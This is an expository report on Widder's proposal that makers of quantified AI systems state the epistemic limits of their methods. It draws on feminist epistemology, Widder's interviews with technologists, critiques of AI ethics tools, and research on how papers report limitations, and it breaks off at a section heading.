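# Humble technical practices: how the makers of computing systems can state the limits of what they know

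## What humble technical practices are and the ideas behind them

Humble technical practices are ways of doing quantified or technical work that deliberately make clear where the knowledge in that work ends. The term comes from David Gray Widder's *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, which appeared in June 2024 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Widder says the practices should state their epistemic limits, meaning the limits of what a method, dataset or system can show or a person can know, "in order to flatten hierarchies of epistemic power". Epistemic power is the power to produce knowledge and to influence what others accept as true. A laboratory that publishes its error rates because candour is good science does only part of what Widder has in mind, since he also wants to change whose knowledge counts.

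AI ethics is the work of finding and arguing about the harms that AI systems do. Much of it goes on in companies and computer science departments where people regard building systems as the real job and ethics as something softer. Numbers help ethics work gain status there. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how the accuracy of facial analysis systems varied with gender and skin type, and their results reached testimony before the US Congress and the national press. Model cards, short standard documents that describe a trained model's intended uses, test results and limitations, have acquired some of the authority of the nutrition label on a food packet. Widder thinks both achievements are important, but he worries that if ethics earns respect by resembling engineering, concerns that people raise from lived experience, meaning situations they have been in themselves, will look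 weak by comparison. Drawing on 75 interviews with technologists, he argues that model cards and similar tools risk legitimizing AI ethics "in equal and opposite measure" to the extent that they marginalize lived experience within it. The phrase is figurative, since nobody has measured the two effects.

Gebru describes a small example of the problem, in which someone responded to a proposal to bring social and cultural understanding into the collection of training data by asking, "What was the algorithmic component of her work?" Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who studied AI laboratories until her death in 1997, identified the same problem in earlier AI. She found that the builders of medical systems counted codified technical expertise as knowledge and left out social context, and she attributed the systems' failure to make useful diagnoses to that omission.

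### Limits within the frame and limits of the frame

Technical papers often include a section headed "limitations" or "threats to validity" (reasons why a study's findings might not support its claims). Widder treats such sections as a minimum. They address possible technical flaws "from within the epistemic frame of the paper", meaning its assumptions about what counts as evidence and as a good question. He asks authors to also point out what cannot be quantified and what people working in other frames might know.

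Widder does not name the two sides of this contrast, so this report calls them limits within the frame and limits of the frame. A limit within the frame is a weakness that people can describe using the work's own method, such as a small sample. A limit of the frame is something the method cannot show, however well someone carries it out.

A fever thermometer has both kinds of limit. If it is accurate to within 0.2°C, that margin of error is a limit within the frame, because the maker can measure it and print it on the box, and a better instrument would shrink it. But no thermometer, however precise, can register how a child with a fever feels. That is a limit of the frame, and a parent gets past it by asking the child. This limit doesn't make the thermometer defective. The problem arises when someone treats the reading as a full account of how the child is, and sends a miserable child to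 school because the display shows 36.8°C.

As a rough test, a limit lies within the frame if more measurement of the same kind, or better measurement, would remove it. The test is rough because people can stretch a frame. A nurse may ask the child to rate the pain from zero to ten, which gives a number to something that had none. The number is useful, but it leaves out most of what the child could say, so the frame is wider but still has an edge. Widder mentions a similar case in AI, in which some researchers who set out to address intersectional oppression (the combined effect of, say, racism and sexism on one person) end up checking whether a system's scores are equal across subgroups. A researcher can carefully report the uncertainty of such a score without ever mentioning the experience that the score replaced.

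### Knowledge from somewhere

The idea that every method has a limit of this kind owes most to Donna Haraway's *Situated Knowledges* (1988), published in *Feminist Studies*. Haraway asked what objectivity could still mean to people convinced that scientists make knowledge in particular places, with particular tools and interests. She saw feminist critics of science pulled towards two answers. The first was that all claims to knowledge are moves in a struggle for power. Haraway had found this argument useful against hostile science, but then found that it also weakened the critics who used it, because treating physics as just a text gave them another excuse not to learn any. The second was to keep insisting on a better account of the real world. She wanted to accept that every claim is historically contingent and still keep a "no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts" of reality.

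Haraway approached the problem by thinking about eyes. Walking her dogs, she wondered how the world looks to an animal with few cells for colour vision and a huge part of its nervous system devoted to smell. An insect's compound eye organizes the world differently again, and so does the camera on a spy satellite. Magazine pictures of the outer planets began as digital signals that technicians reassembled and coloured, but the magazine presented them as if readers were simply looking at the planets. Every eye and instrument actively picks things out in its own partial way. Haraway calls the pretence of seeing everything from no particular place the "god trick"; later writers, including Widder, mostly call it the "view from nowhere".

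Haraway's alternative is situated knowledge, the idea that all knowledge comes from a particular position and is partial. She argues that objectivity depends on this partiality, writing that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". Her reason is that when people say where they stand and what they are looking through, others can question them and hold them responsible for their claims. No one can be held responsible for a claim presented as coming from nowhere.

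The same reasoning rules out relativism, the view that all perspectives are equally good. Haraway calls it "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". If every position is as good as every other, nobody has to defend theirs, and the responsibility that situated knowledge was meant to secure is lost. Haraway's argument therefore doesn't support reading Widder's request to respect other ways of knowing as a request to stop judging between claims, though a critic might read it that way.

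Haraway prefers the vantage points of the powerless because people at the bottom of a hierarchy have a decent chance of noticing the god trick. But she does not think that being powerless is enough to make people see truly. She warns against romanticizing their vantage points, which she says need critical examination like any other, and she holds that even self-knowledge takes interpretation. Widder is less guarded when he calls the sharing of lived experience "the preeminent and most true form" of AI ethics practice. Haraway's essay gives good reason to hear such accounts early and give them weight, but not to leave them unexamined. Widder's wording does not make clear which he means.

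### From seeing to building

Lucy Suchman's *Located accountabilities in technology production* (2002) applied the argument to people who make things. Suchman, an anthropologist, had worked for twenty years inside a multinational technology company. Haraway had written that people might become answerable for what they learn how to see, and Suchman added "for what we learn how to build".

She set out three stances that designers can take. In design from nowhere, anonymous experts deliver solutions to anonymous users, and no one can locate responsibility for the result. In detached intimacy, designers are absorbed in their own profession and company, a world that refers mostly to itself and keeps out the people who might seriously challenge it. She recommends the third stance, located accountability. Designers who take it work out where they stand among the people who make, adapt and use a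 system, and they take responsibility for their part while admitting that they do not control the whole.

Suchman's main case is a large law firm where temporary staff coded documents for litigation. They worked on a lower floor that the lawyers seldom visited, and the lawyers described the coding as mindless labour and a prime target for automation or outsourcing. When Suchman's team visited, it found a lively group, under an experienced supervisor, examining thousands of documents and judging how to encode each one so that the resulting database would be valid and usable. The team was designing a tool to take over some of the tedium and leave the judgement to the coders when it learned that senior management was considering moving the whole operation to the Philippines to save money. It then gave a presentation explaining the interpretive work in coding and what the firm would lose without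 it.

The case shows a limit of the frame in an ordinary office. Management could have compared the cost per document to the cent and still left out the judgement the work required. Suchman did not expect the presentation alone to change management's mind. The coders kept their place, at least for the time being, after they had merged two steps of their work into one and successfully countered outside firms' claims to do accurate work much more cheaply. They also had to win on management's terms. This is a single case told by a participant, but it suggests that making a hidden kind of knowledge visible may not be enough for it to influence decisions.

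### Positivism and interpretivism

The dispute about numbers rests on an older one about research in general. Positivism holds that reality exists outside the human mind, that investigators are independent of what they study, and that research should seek universal truths, chiefly through scientific method and quantitative data. Interpretivism holds that people construct reality socially and that understanding grows out of the interaction between investigator and subject, so its methods tend to be qualitative. *Research Paradigms* (2014), a one-page comparison from In the Library with the Lead Pipe, places postpositivism between them, since it retains external reality and the goal of objectivity but holds that observers cannot be fully independent. According to eCampusOntario's summary in an open textbook, positivists try to control subjectivity and avoid bias, whereas interpretivists consider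 the researcher's subjectivity essential to the work.

A strict positivist may well treat a limit of the frame as a measurement problem that someone will solve later, or as something that was never knowledge, while an interpretivist sees it as the normal condition of any inquiry. Widder works as an interpretivist and acknowledges that positivists find the absence of a view from nowhere unacceptable.

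He also adopts the point that positivism and interpretivism may be incompatible as philosophies, but the methods people associate with them, counting and interviewing respectively, can work together. This keeps his proposal from becoming an attack on statistics, because a researcher can count things without claiming to observe from a neutral position. Guba and Lincoln (1994), in *Competing Paradigms in Qualitative Research*, give a small example of how researchers can acknowledge their position. Before comparing four research paradigms, they say they are committed to one of them, constructivism, a close relative of interpretivism, and suggest that readers may want to take this into account.

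### Why a frame is hard to see from inside

Haraway and Suchman explain why what people know depends on their position, but they say less about why people with authority so rarely notice this about their own knowledge. To explain that, Widder draws on the philosopher Kristie Dotson, whose 2014 article on epistemic oppression later appeared in French as *Conceptualiser l'oppression épistémique* (2018). Epistemic oppression is persistent exclusion that hinders a person's contribution to producing knowledge. Epistemic power, in Dotson's account, is the advantages and disadvantages in producing knowledge that come with different social positions, with the resources attached to them, and with whole systems of knowing. Epistemic power often accompanies political and economic power, but it can exist without them.

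Dotson distinguishes three degrees of exclusion by how much would have to change to end each one, and illustrates them with Plato's cave, where chained prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall.

- In the first degree, the other prisoners hold an unfounded prejudice against those on the left and discount what they report. The group already values credibility; it needs to apply that value properly.
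- In the second degree, the shared language grew up around what the prisoners in the middle and on the right can see, and it lacks words for shadows visible only from the left. Here the group has to revise its concepts. The real-world parallel is sexual harassment, which women suffered before there was a term for it.
- In the third degree, the prisoner at the far left notices something that suggests the cave is larger than everyone supposes. This prisoner can put the point perfectly well. The others still hear nonsense, or lies, or dangerous ideas, because accepting it would upset their whole way of making sense of things.

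Resilience protects that way of making sense. A system's resilience is the amount of disturbance it can absorb before it has to change its structure. Dotson sees some value in resilience, since people could learn nothing without some stability. But it also produces a vicious circle, because people must use their own system of knowledge to examine that system. They find what it allows them to find and come away reassured.

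Dotson calls the third degree irreducible, meaning that the main obstacle lies in systems of knowledge themselves and would remain even if social and political power were shared fairly. Taylor Rogers disputes this in *Resisting Epistemic Oppression*, arguing that epistemic power cannot be separated from social or political power, so no form of the problem is purely epistemic. Widder's proposal can hold whichever view is right, since he describes epistemic power as tied to economic and political power and often arising from them.

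The vicious circle is a more serious problem for Widder. If a frame hides its own limits, an author working inside it cannot simply list what it leaves out, as one lists the weaknesses of a sample. This helps explain why he asks technical authors only for a "gesturing towards" the limits of quantification. His stated reason is that anything more would probably strike colleagues as nonsensical until the practice becomes routine. Dotson's argument provides another reason, which is that the author can direct readers to people outside the frame and let them describe what it leaves out.

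### What the proposal asks for

Widder takes a motto from the poet and essayist Audre Lorde: "The master's tools will never dismantle the master's house." The tool he objects to is the claim to a neutral view from nowhere, which often uses quantification. He says explicitly that numbers themselves are not the tool. He values several uses of them, including people tracking their own bodies to understand their experience better, researchers documenting wider patterns of oppression, and studies of things that affect everyone's life on a scale too large for anyone to perceive directly. His warning also covers these uses, because a count made in a good cause can crowd out other accounts as easily as any other count.

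Error bars do not meet the request either, because they show only how uncertain a figure is given the method that produced it. Widder wants authors also to acknowledge that large-scale data analysis offers an incomplete view, and to point readers to other forms of knowledge about the same problem. He wants them to cite marginalized scholars and disciplines, recognize sources outside companies and universities, and give people with lived experience a platform as experts on the problems they face. He suggests that talks and conversations may be easier places to start than papers, and that prominent stages may be especially effective. He wants people who hold other kinds of power, through race, gender or wealth, to be the first to share or cede epistemic power. Academics may also draw a salary for collecting accounts of harm from people who often receive neither pay nor recognition for giving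 them.

Widder presents this as a sketch, with no template and no criterion for telling a serious acknowledgement from a token one. On a literal reading, a single sentence conceding that "qualitative perspectives also matter" would count as a gesture.

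## The interview study and the argument for the proposal

Widder developed the idea of humble technical practices from interviews with people who build technology, so the argument for it depends partly on what those interviews can show. He spoke remotely with 75 technologists between early 2021 and late 2023. Most worked in companies, from startups to multinationals. Many worked on open source projects, several were academics, and a smaller group were activists who questioned the development of policing and prison technology where they lived. Most were in North America and Europe, with others in Asia and Africa. When asked their gender, 57 said they were men, 13 women and four non-binary, and one declined to answer.

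He found them through purposive recruitment, seeking out people whose situation bears on the question, and snowball recruitment, asking participants to introduce others. Most interviews lasted about an hour, though one took 25 minutes and another three hours. Widder tailored his questions to each person rather than following a fixed list. He then used inductive thematic analysis, drawing themes from the transcripts instead of choosing them beforehand. This design suits his interpretivist view that people are experts on their own experience. The results cannot be used to estimate how common anything is, because the sample is not random and participants did not all answer the same questions.

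Widder also states his own position. He is a man with formal training in computer science, his mentors were feminist scholars of science and technology, and he has organized against surveillance and policing technology. He says he wrote the paper to try to reconcile the language of computer science with that of the activists. He expects his position to limit who will talk to him and to influence his conclusions. He thinks the men in technical roles, who made up most of the sample, saw him as one of their own. Such statements help sceptical readers look for bias. For example, a researcher who campaigns against surveillance technology may be quick to accept complaints about the industry as justified.

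### What participants described

Widder often asked people which work excited them and which felt like a chore. The chore they named most often was the paperwork for releasing a new system, which included ethics questionnaires and often model cards. One participant called it "light work". A machine learning engineer with a master's degree, the only woman on her team, had gone through the release steps for one product, and from then on her colleagues left them to her. She said they reasoned that she knew how to do it, so she should go ahead.

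Another engineer wanted to make the same paperwork more credible by automating it. He complained that many answers on his organization's model card were "subjective", since a colleague with the same model and data might answer differently. His team was building tools to calculate the contents automatically, and he hadn't worked out whether a person needed to answer the questions at all. Widder reads this as a belief that ethical questions have one right answer. But the engineer also had a practical reason to worry, because a reader who gets two different descriptions of one model can't tell which to believe. Automation solves that problem for an error rate, but when the question is who might suffer if the system fails, the disagreement between colleagues may be the most useful information on the card.

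Widder's longest case is about a developer of virtual reality software who was the only woman of colour on her team. When she used the system, she saw white hands where her own should have been. She asked the team to let users choose a skin colour and to support people with one hand, as a well-known program already did. She first cited papers on how diversity brings users back to a product, but that failed. She then told her colleagues what it was like to see the white hands, but didn't press the point because she feared they would attribute it to a quirk of her identity. They eventually told her that nobody had asked for the feature, meaning no paying customer had. The team made the hands grey for everyone, a result she called "colorblind" and disliked.

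Some participants had found settings where people gave more weight to personal experience. One had organized a discussion of AI ethics with only women colleagues, and said that harm from technology came up there as part of people's lives instead of as "an abstract intellectual conversation". Thinking of her family's origins in Latin America, she felt able to raise foreign intervention as a concern. In mixed groups at work, she said, men "take up space in particular ways". An anthropologist who had given birth remembered the opposite kind of setting, an AI ethics class in which men signed up to lead the discussion of a news article about Google knowing that a woman is pregnant before she does. The men talked about periods and pregnancy without acknowledging that these were bodily experiences for some people.

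### The argument in steps

To connect these cases Widder borrows from Sara Ahmed, who studied how universities handle complaints of harassment. Ahmed found that institutions could hear a complaint only when it came in a form they recognized, and that people who put their complaints in that form strengthened its hold. Widder doesn't number his own argument, but it can be set out like this:

1. In technical organizations, people treat building systems as the real work and ethics as a lesser task.
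2. They trust numbers, automated tools and published studies, because these seem not to depend on who is speaking.
3. People who want ethics taken seriously therefore present it in those forms, and to some extent they succeed.
4. Each success reinforces the expectation that a serious concern will come in such a form.
5. A first-hand account can't take that form without losing much of its content, so it looks like mere opinion.
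6. Quantification therefore raises the standing of AI ethics "in equal and opposite measure" to the standing that lived experience loses within it.
7. People who do quantified work should make its epistemic limits clear, so that other kinds of knowledge have room.

### What the interviews can support

The low status of ethics work is the best-supported finding. People in different jobs described it independently, and their accounts agree with Forsythe's observations in earlier AI laboratories. It is harder to say why the work fell to the only woman on one team. Her sex may explain it, and Widder cites earlier research in which women in technology communities did much of the less valued work, such as writing documentation. Whoever first masters a tedious procedure also often gets stuck with it. One interview can't separate the two explanations, and both may be true.

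The interviews also show people appealing to outside authority. In a group discussion that Widder observed, participants supported their ethical points with *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, *Bowling Alone*, Dunbar's number and a study from "1998 or 96, something like that". These appeals rely mostly on books and scholars, and little on measurement. Widder groups quantification, automation and citation together because all three let a speaker seem to stand outside the argument. This diagnosis is reasonable, but a remedy aimed at the limits of quantification addresses only part of the problem.

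Most of the evidence on whether the strategy works comes from outside the interviews, from the public reception of facial analysis audits and model cards. The interviews give some reason for doubt, because the people who fill in model cards call them a chore. A company can officially approve a format that its engineers have very little respect for. If that is true of model cards, quantification has gained AI ethics less standing than the argument assumes.

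The clearest support for the claim that demands for objectivity push experience aside comes from a man who made deepfakes, realistic synthetic videos of people, as part of a professional community. He was bothered that public debate focused on faked politicians when most deepfakes were pornography made without the consent of the people shown. He wanted an "objective" conversation about benefits and disadvantages. Yet he then wondered whether the pornography mattered much, since no one really knew how many users made it and its quality was lower than that of his colleagues' work. He treated the lack of a user count as a reason to set aside a harm he already knew about, even though he had just estimated that about 90% of deepfakes were pornography.

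The virtual reality case supports the claim less well than its prominence suggests. The developer's experience failed to persuade her team, but so had the papers she cited first. The lack of customer demand decided the matter. If she had brought a survey showing that thousands of buyers wanted a choice of skin colours, she might well have won, but probably because of the sales and not because the evidence was a number. Widder fairly describes her as caught in a double bind, but statements about the limits of quantification would not have got her out of it.

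The interviews also can't show that quantified ethics lowers the standing of experience. That would require a comparison, for instance between similar teams with and without model cards, or within one company before and after it adopted them. The laboratories Forsythe studied disregarded social knowledge decades before model cards existed, so the cards can't have started the problem. Widder mostly writes of "entrenching" a hierarchy, which is compatible with this. But the phrase "equal and opposite", taken literally, implies a fixed quantity of legitimacy, so that any gain for one side is a loss for the other. The sample also over-represents failures, because some participants talked to Widder after their employers had done nothing about ethical concerns they raised at work, and people whose employers listened had less to report.

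### Whether the two kinds of evidence must compete

Numbers and experience compete for time in a meeting. If a team spends all of it on a table of error rates, nobody hears from the colleague who sees white hands in her headset. But the two can work together as evidence, as one of Widder's own cases shows. A man whose company was developing a body-scanning product said that his team volunteered as its first subjects and learned how personal it feels to have a machine evaluate one's body. They built a tutorial that warned users they might find the results shocking and explained each measurement with some of the research behind it. He also attributed the effort to a passion for the customer, so the team acted on its experience partly because doing so was good for business.

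Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025) give a more detailed example in *Making Power Explicable in AI*. They worked with software that graded brain tumours from scans and highlighted in colour the regions behind its answer. Researchers often score such explanations by plausibility, meaning how closely the highlighted regions match what a human expert would point to. In one review, 62 of 181 papers used this criterion, making it the most common. But when a neurosurgeon said he was satisfied with an explanation and could trust the prediction, the team noticed that the prediction was wrong, so a plausible explanation could evidently mislead. Other surgeons explained why the coloured maps didn't help them at all. One compared them to answering a question about what makes a car go by showing the dashboard with a little red on several of the controls.

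So the doctors' remarks exposed a fault in a standard measure. But the satisfied surgeon was mistaken, and the team could see this only because it had the correct answer. Measurement also revealed a pattern that any one doctor would have found hard to notice. In tests with 35 neurosurgeons, seeing the software's answers raised their accuracy to about the software's level, 88%, and adding the explanations raised it no further. The surgeons changed their minds only when the software disagreed with them, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests they were deferring to it. Jin and colleagues needed both the doctors' remarks and the measurements to learn all this. It must have helped that the people describing their experience were neurosurgeons, whom engineers have good reason to take seriously. The virtual reality developer had no such standing, a difference Widder describes as one of epistemic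 power.

### Gender Shades, counting feminicide and the master's tools

Widder cites work in which counting helped people with little power. The best known is Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit of three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but never more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Before the audit, face-detection software had failed to find Buolamwini's face until she put on a white mask, a story she has often told. That experience led her to the audit's question. The error rates made her story hard to dismiss as one person's bad luck, and the story helped the public understand the error rates. This mutual support is difficult to reconcile with the idea of a fixed stock of legitimacy.

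The audit is still limited by its framing. It could show that the systems worked badly for darker-skinned women, but not whether those women wanted cameras to classify them in the first place. A company can respond by making its product more accurate without considering whether they wanted it. Widder's worry applies here, and a short statement in such an audit that accuracy is only one of the things at stake would be a humble technical practice in his sense.

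His other main example is Catherine D'Ignazio's book *Counting Feminicide* (2024). Feminicide is the killing of women because they are women, and D'Ignazio writes about activists, many of them in Latin America, who compile their own records of these deaths where official figures are missing or poor. The activists use their numbers to challenge a state that has not counted the deaths. A family that knows how one woman died can also learn from these records that her death is part of a pattern, which they could not have learned from their own loss alone.

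Widder extends his warning even to such cases because of an argument from Audre Lorde, whose line about the master's tools comes from a speech to a conference of mostly white feminist academics. Lorde told them that they were fighting patriarchy with its own habits of exclusion. She conceded that the master's tools might allow people temporarily "to beat him at his own game", but said that only the narrowest changes are possible when such tools are the means of inquiry. Widder similarly asks what AI ethics rules out if it relies on neutral, quantified objectivity for its legitimacy.

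The parallel explains some cases well. A company that improves its accuracy figures after an audit and goes on selling the same product has made the narrow change that Lorde described. In a way, the law firm in Suchman's study did the same, since its document coders kept their jobs by competing on cost and accuracy. But Lorde was speaking about who was present at an academic conference, and her "never" is a political judgement that Widder applies to a different setting without separate evidence. He also relies on tools that academic institutions recognize, such as a named method of analysis and a long list of references. This suggests that people can use a respectable form without accepting everything that usually comes with it. It doesn't refute Widder, since he objects to the pretence of neutrality and declares his own position openly.

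### The pragmatist objection

In *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) give the fullest defence of measurement against critics of this general kind. They reject both the belief that better technology will cure society's failings ("sociotechnical dogmatism") and the habit of seeing mainly harm in technology ("sociotechnical skepticism"). They defend a pragmatic approach, which means judging each system by its effects in its setting, compared with the available alternatives.

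The comparison between measurement and its alternatives matters most here. When an organization declines to quantify a hard decision, someone still makes it, usually an expert or an official. Watson and colleagues point out that expert judgement is open to bias, whim and fraud, and that critics who reject measurement may hand the decision back to the institutions that caused the problem. They also cite Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who in 2019 found racial bias in a health screening algorithm that affected millions of Americans. Simulations suggested that correcting it would nearly triple the number of Black patients who received attention for chronic illness. A patient whom such a system passes over cannot know that sicker or healthier people elsewhere got a different answer, so someone has to compare the records to find the bias.

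Their second argument concerns trade-offs. Suppose a bank can choose among several models for deciding on loans, and the most accurate one treats two groups less equally than some of the others. Economists use the term Pareto frontier for the models that can't improve on either accuracy or fairness without getting worse on the other. When the bank chooses among these models, it decides how much accuracy to give up for fairness, even if nobody there ever discusses it. Watson and colleagues quote Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who conclude that thinking about fairness less quantitatively obscures the trade-off without removing it. Once the trade-off is in figures, people outside the bank can object to the choice it made.

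The same body of mathematics also shows its own limits. A tutorial in 2018 listed 21 competing definitions of fairness, and researchers have proved that several of the most popular can't all hold at once except in trivial cases. The proofs don't establish which definition to give up. Technical people, using only technical methods, found where their problem becomes a choice between values. This is encouraging for Widder's proposal because it means authors can sometimes find a limit of their frame from inside, even though they need other people to tell them what lies beyond it.

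Watson and colleagues criticize writers whose views are stronger than Widder's, such as those who hold that the logic of computation is unfit to address injustice at all. Like Widder, they want numbers and qualitative work side by side, but they disagree with him about which should take priority. Widder ends his paper by calling on people to speak from experience "without reaching for other sources of legitimacy". Taken literally, that would be poor advice for many of those he wants to help, including Buolamwini, who would have described her experience with the white mask without going on to measure the error rates of commercial systems.

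The pragmatist position raises a further objection, which is that experience is also partial and people's experiences conflict. The deepfake maker was speaking from experience when he played down pornography, since he judged the problem by the skilled professionals he worked with. If lived experience carries authority simply because it is lived, his does too, and Widder needs to explain why the experience of the women in the videos should count for more.

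The other objection is that shared standards protect people with little influence. If ethical questions have no agreed form, the most senior or most confident person tends to settle them. Widder cites research by Michael Madaio and colleagues, who found that practitioners saw career risks in speaking up about fairness and that checklists could empower them to do it. A junior employee can point to an unticked box without saying anything about herself. The virtual reality developer who worried about seeming "intense" might have welcomed a checklist that asked whether users could change the colour of their hands.

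### Replies from Haraway and Harding

Haraway holds that all knowledge is partial. If so, partiality is not a special objection to knowledge from experience, though every vantage point still needs examining. The deepfake maker may speak from his own experience, but others can ask what it equips him to judge. He can judge how well a video is made, but he is badly placed to judge what it does to the woman whose face is in it.

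The philosopher Sandra Harding, whose idea of "strong objectivity" Widder compares to Haraway's, gives a reason to start with people like that woman. In a 1992 essay, she argued that the usual methods for removing bias are too weak, because researchers who check each other's work can catch an assumption that only some of them hold, but not one they all share. She proposed starting inquiry from the lives of people whom the research community has left out, and examining the researchers' own assumptions as critically as their data. Jin and colleagues draw on related work in feminist philosophy when they describe objectivity "as a property of communities rather than individuals".

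A team can begin from someone's life without giving that person the last word, which helps when accounts conflict. The virtual reality developer is the best authority on what she saw in the headset and how it felt, and her account gives the team a question that none of her colleagues had thought to ask. She is one voice among many on whether most users of colour would want to choose a skin tone or would be content with grey, and a survey would be a sensible way to find out. Two users could report opposite reactions to the grey hands without either being wrong. On this reading, experience has priority in raising questions and in describing what a situation is like, but not in establishing how widespread something is or what caused it.

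Harding's argument also applies to standards. A checklist protects only against the harms its writers thought of, so it will miss any harm they all overlook. People with little influence gain most from standards they have helped to write, which is partly why Widder supports audits led by activists and affected communities. This is a good reason to change who sets the standards, but it isn't a reason to do without them.

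### Later use of the proposal

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that uses humble technical practices under that name, or that tests whether they change how people treat other kinds of knowledge. Researchers have so far drawn on Widder's account of the problem more than on his proposal. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) cite him for the finding that ethics work grounded in lived experience loses legitimacy while other work gains it through quantification. The three are graduate students trained in computer science, and they analysed their own experiences through 16 hours of recorded discussion over six months. Established researchers had warned them against becoming "merely" the ethics person in their field. Their account agrees with Widder's, but they work from the same feminist theory and write only about themselves, so their study adds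 cases to his but isn't an independent test.

One of their stories bears directly on the proposal. An introductory data science assignment had students prepare medical records for a model of insurance risk by deleting people who were too far from the statistical norm. The three recognized themselves among the kinds of people they were deleting. A discussion question then asked the class to reflect on who was missing and how the model might fail them. But the exercise continued with the reduced data, and students could not contest this because an automatic grader marked their work. The course had explicitly acknowledged a limit of its method without changing what anyone did, which Raman and colleagues call ethics-washing.

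Others have made similar proposals. Jin and colleagues, who do not cite Widder, recommend that AI researchers put as much effort into "limitation analysis" as into measuring performance. Their analysis covers both weaknesses that later work may repair and intrinsic limits that no technical progress will remove, which is close to the distinction between limits within the frame and limits of the frame. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that a frame is invisible from inside and that epistemic humility is the right practical response. It recommends, among other things, holding beliefs provisionally and, where one model feeds another, passing the uncertainty along the whole chain, because models that are each well calibrated can still produce a poorly calibrated result when combined. These are mostly habits of careful inference. Widder also wants to give people outside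 the technical frame more say, and that aim needs a different kind of test.

Such a test would not be hard to design. A researcher could give two groups of engineers the same technical report, adding a statement of what its numbers leave out for only one group. Both groups would then read a first-hand account of harm from the same system, and the researcher would compare how credible they found the account and whether they would change anything in response. The proposal would need rethinking if the statement made no difference, or if it led readers to trust the numbers more because the report seemed candid.

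## Stating limits in research papers

Researchers already expect to say something in a technical paper about what their work can't establish, so papers are a natural place to start a humble technical practice. Widder also wants them to point readers to other knowledge about the problem and to the people who hold it. They can do some of this by citing work on the same subject from outside computer science. But much of what people know about a system never reaches an academic journal. For example, a tenants' association may have the best record of how a landlord's screening software treats applicants, but few computer scientists would think to cite its newsletter.

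Widder doesn't say why he expects this to be easier in talks than in print, but one reason may be that speakers can see how colleagues react. He worries that colleagues will hear such remarks as nonsense, and cites Helen Verran on the "deep, awkward silences" that follow when scientists hear indigenous knowledge claims they believe to be false. A speaker can respond to such a silence by offering an example or taking a question, whereas an author may learn of it months later from a reviewer's report. A speaker can also give someone else the microphone, which shares a platform more directly than citing them does. And younger researchers at a prominent talk can see a respected colleague say such things without losing the audience's respect.

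People who use a result later usually find it in the paper, so they will miss a caveat that the speaker gave only in a talk. Widder doesn't discuss this drawback. Widder also warns that when organizers give lived experience its own conference track or side meeting, others may find it hard to see it as worthy of the same room.

### Confession, dismissal and reflection

Medical researchers have studied their own limitations sections for longer than computer scientists have. Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012), in *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies*, describe a keyword search of 400 papers from leading medical journals. Only 17% used any word for limitations, and none discussed how a limitation could affect the conclusion. When two people instead read the abstracts and discussions of 300 papers, they found that 73% acknowledged at least one limitation, with a median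 of three. Of these limitations, 62% concerned errors within the study, such as faulty measurement or a missing variable, and the rest concerned whether the results applied to ordinary patients. Better measurement or a broader sample would fix most of them, so they are limits within the frame.

Authors differ as much in how they write about limitations as in how many they admit. *The art of limitations* (Lingard, 2015) distinguishes three styles, and Lingard returned to them with Christopher Watling in a 2021 book chapter.

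- **The Confessional** asks readers to forgive a flaw. The authors collected data at only one site, for instance, because money was short.
- **The Dismissal** admits a problem and waves it away. People may behave differently when a researcher is watching, the authors concede, but they are confident that their results hold anyway.
- **The Reflection** explains where the uncertainty comes from and what it means for someone who wants to use the findings.

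Lingard attributes the first two styles to peer review. Authors confess flaws so that reviewers won't think they missed them, and dismiss flaws because reviewers use admitted ones as grounds for rejection. Her example of a Reflection comes from a study of innovation among academic paediatricians. The researchers say that their choice of doctors may explain why they heard so much about research. They add that their theory, about how experts adapt to new problems, drew their attention to thinking and away from organizations and culture.

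The remark about theory describes a limit of the frame, because interviewing more paediatricians would not help if the theory determines what the researchers listen for. Few readers in medical education would find the remark strange, so Widder's expectation that such remarks will sound like nonsense may hold mainly in fields where people seldom discuss theories of this kind. Technical authors could adopt this way of stating limits from neighbouring fields.

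### REAL ML: a tool for authors

Machine learning researchers had weaker habits of stating limitations than researchers in many other sciences. In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) set out to learn why and to build a tool that would help. They worked with 30 researchers in three stages. First they interviewed 20 machine learning researchers, each of whom used the current draft of the tool to look for limitations in one of their own papers. They then interviewed six researchers who knew machine learning but were also experts in fields such as psychology or research ethics, hoping they would notice norms that insiders took for granted. Finally, four machine learning researchers used a nearly finished version on their own, with papers they were preparing to submit.

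Over half of the participants feared that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely. One said reviewers may reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many. This researcher disclosed only a few, even when they knew of others, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another kept to three or four per paper. A participant who studied attacks on AI systems had left out limitations with possible harms to society because other machine learning papers didn't mention societal impacts. Two junior researchers' advisors had told them they listed too many limitations. Reviewers also value results that apply widely, and one participant said that as a result "you want to overemphasize your generalizability", even when the results don't generalize.

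Most of these people were hiding limits that every reviewer in their field would understand. Widder asks researchers to state limits of the frame, which is riskier because a reviewer may not see why they belong in the paper. One participant had tested a model on a dataset of exclusively Western music. This researcher could have written two more pages about how poorly a dataset carried over to other cultures and what that meant for society, but thought this "would probably be a waste of time for the ML research audience".

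Participants also disagreed about "known unknowns", the things researchers know they haven't tested. An expert in social science methods wanted authors to make every "I don't know" explicit, along with the conditions under which they do know. A cognitive psychologist objected that speculative warnings discourage later work and can do harm. The psychologist cited advice to pregnant women that lasted for decades, frightened many people, and turned out to have no basis when somebody checked.

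This objection matters for humble technical practices because they can lead authors to write about things their study didn't examine. But the advice to pregnant women asserted a risk, while a team that writes "we did not ask patients why they stayed away" asserts only a fact about its own study. Authors can meet most of the objection by saying what they didn't find out and who might know, without guessing at the answer. Smith and colleagues similarly advise starting with what you know and labeling any speculation as speculation.

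#### Working through the tool

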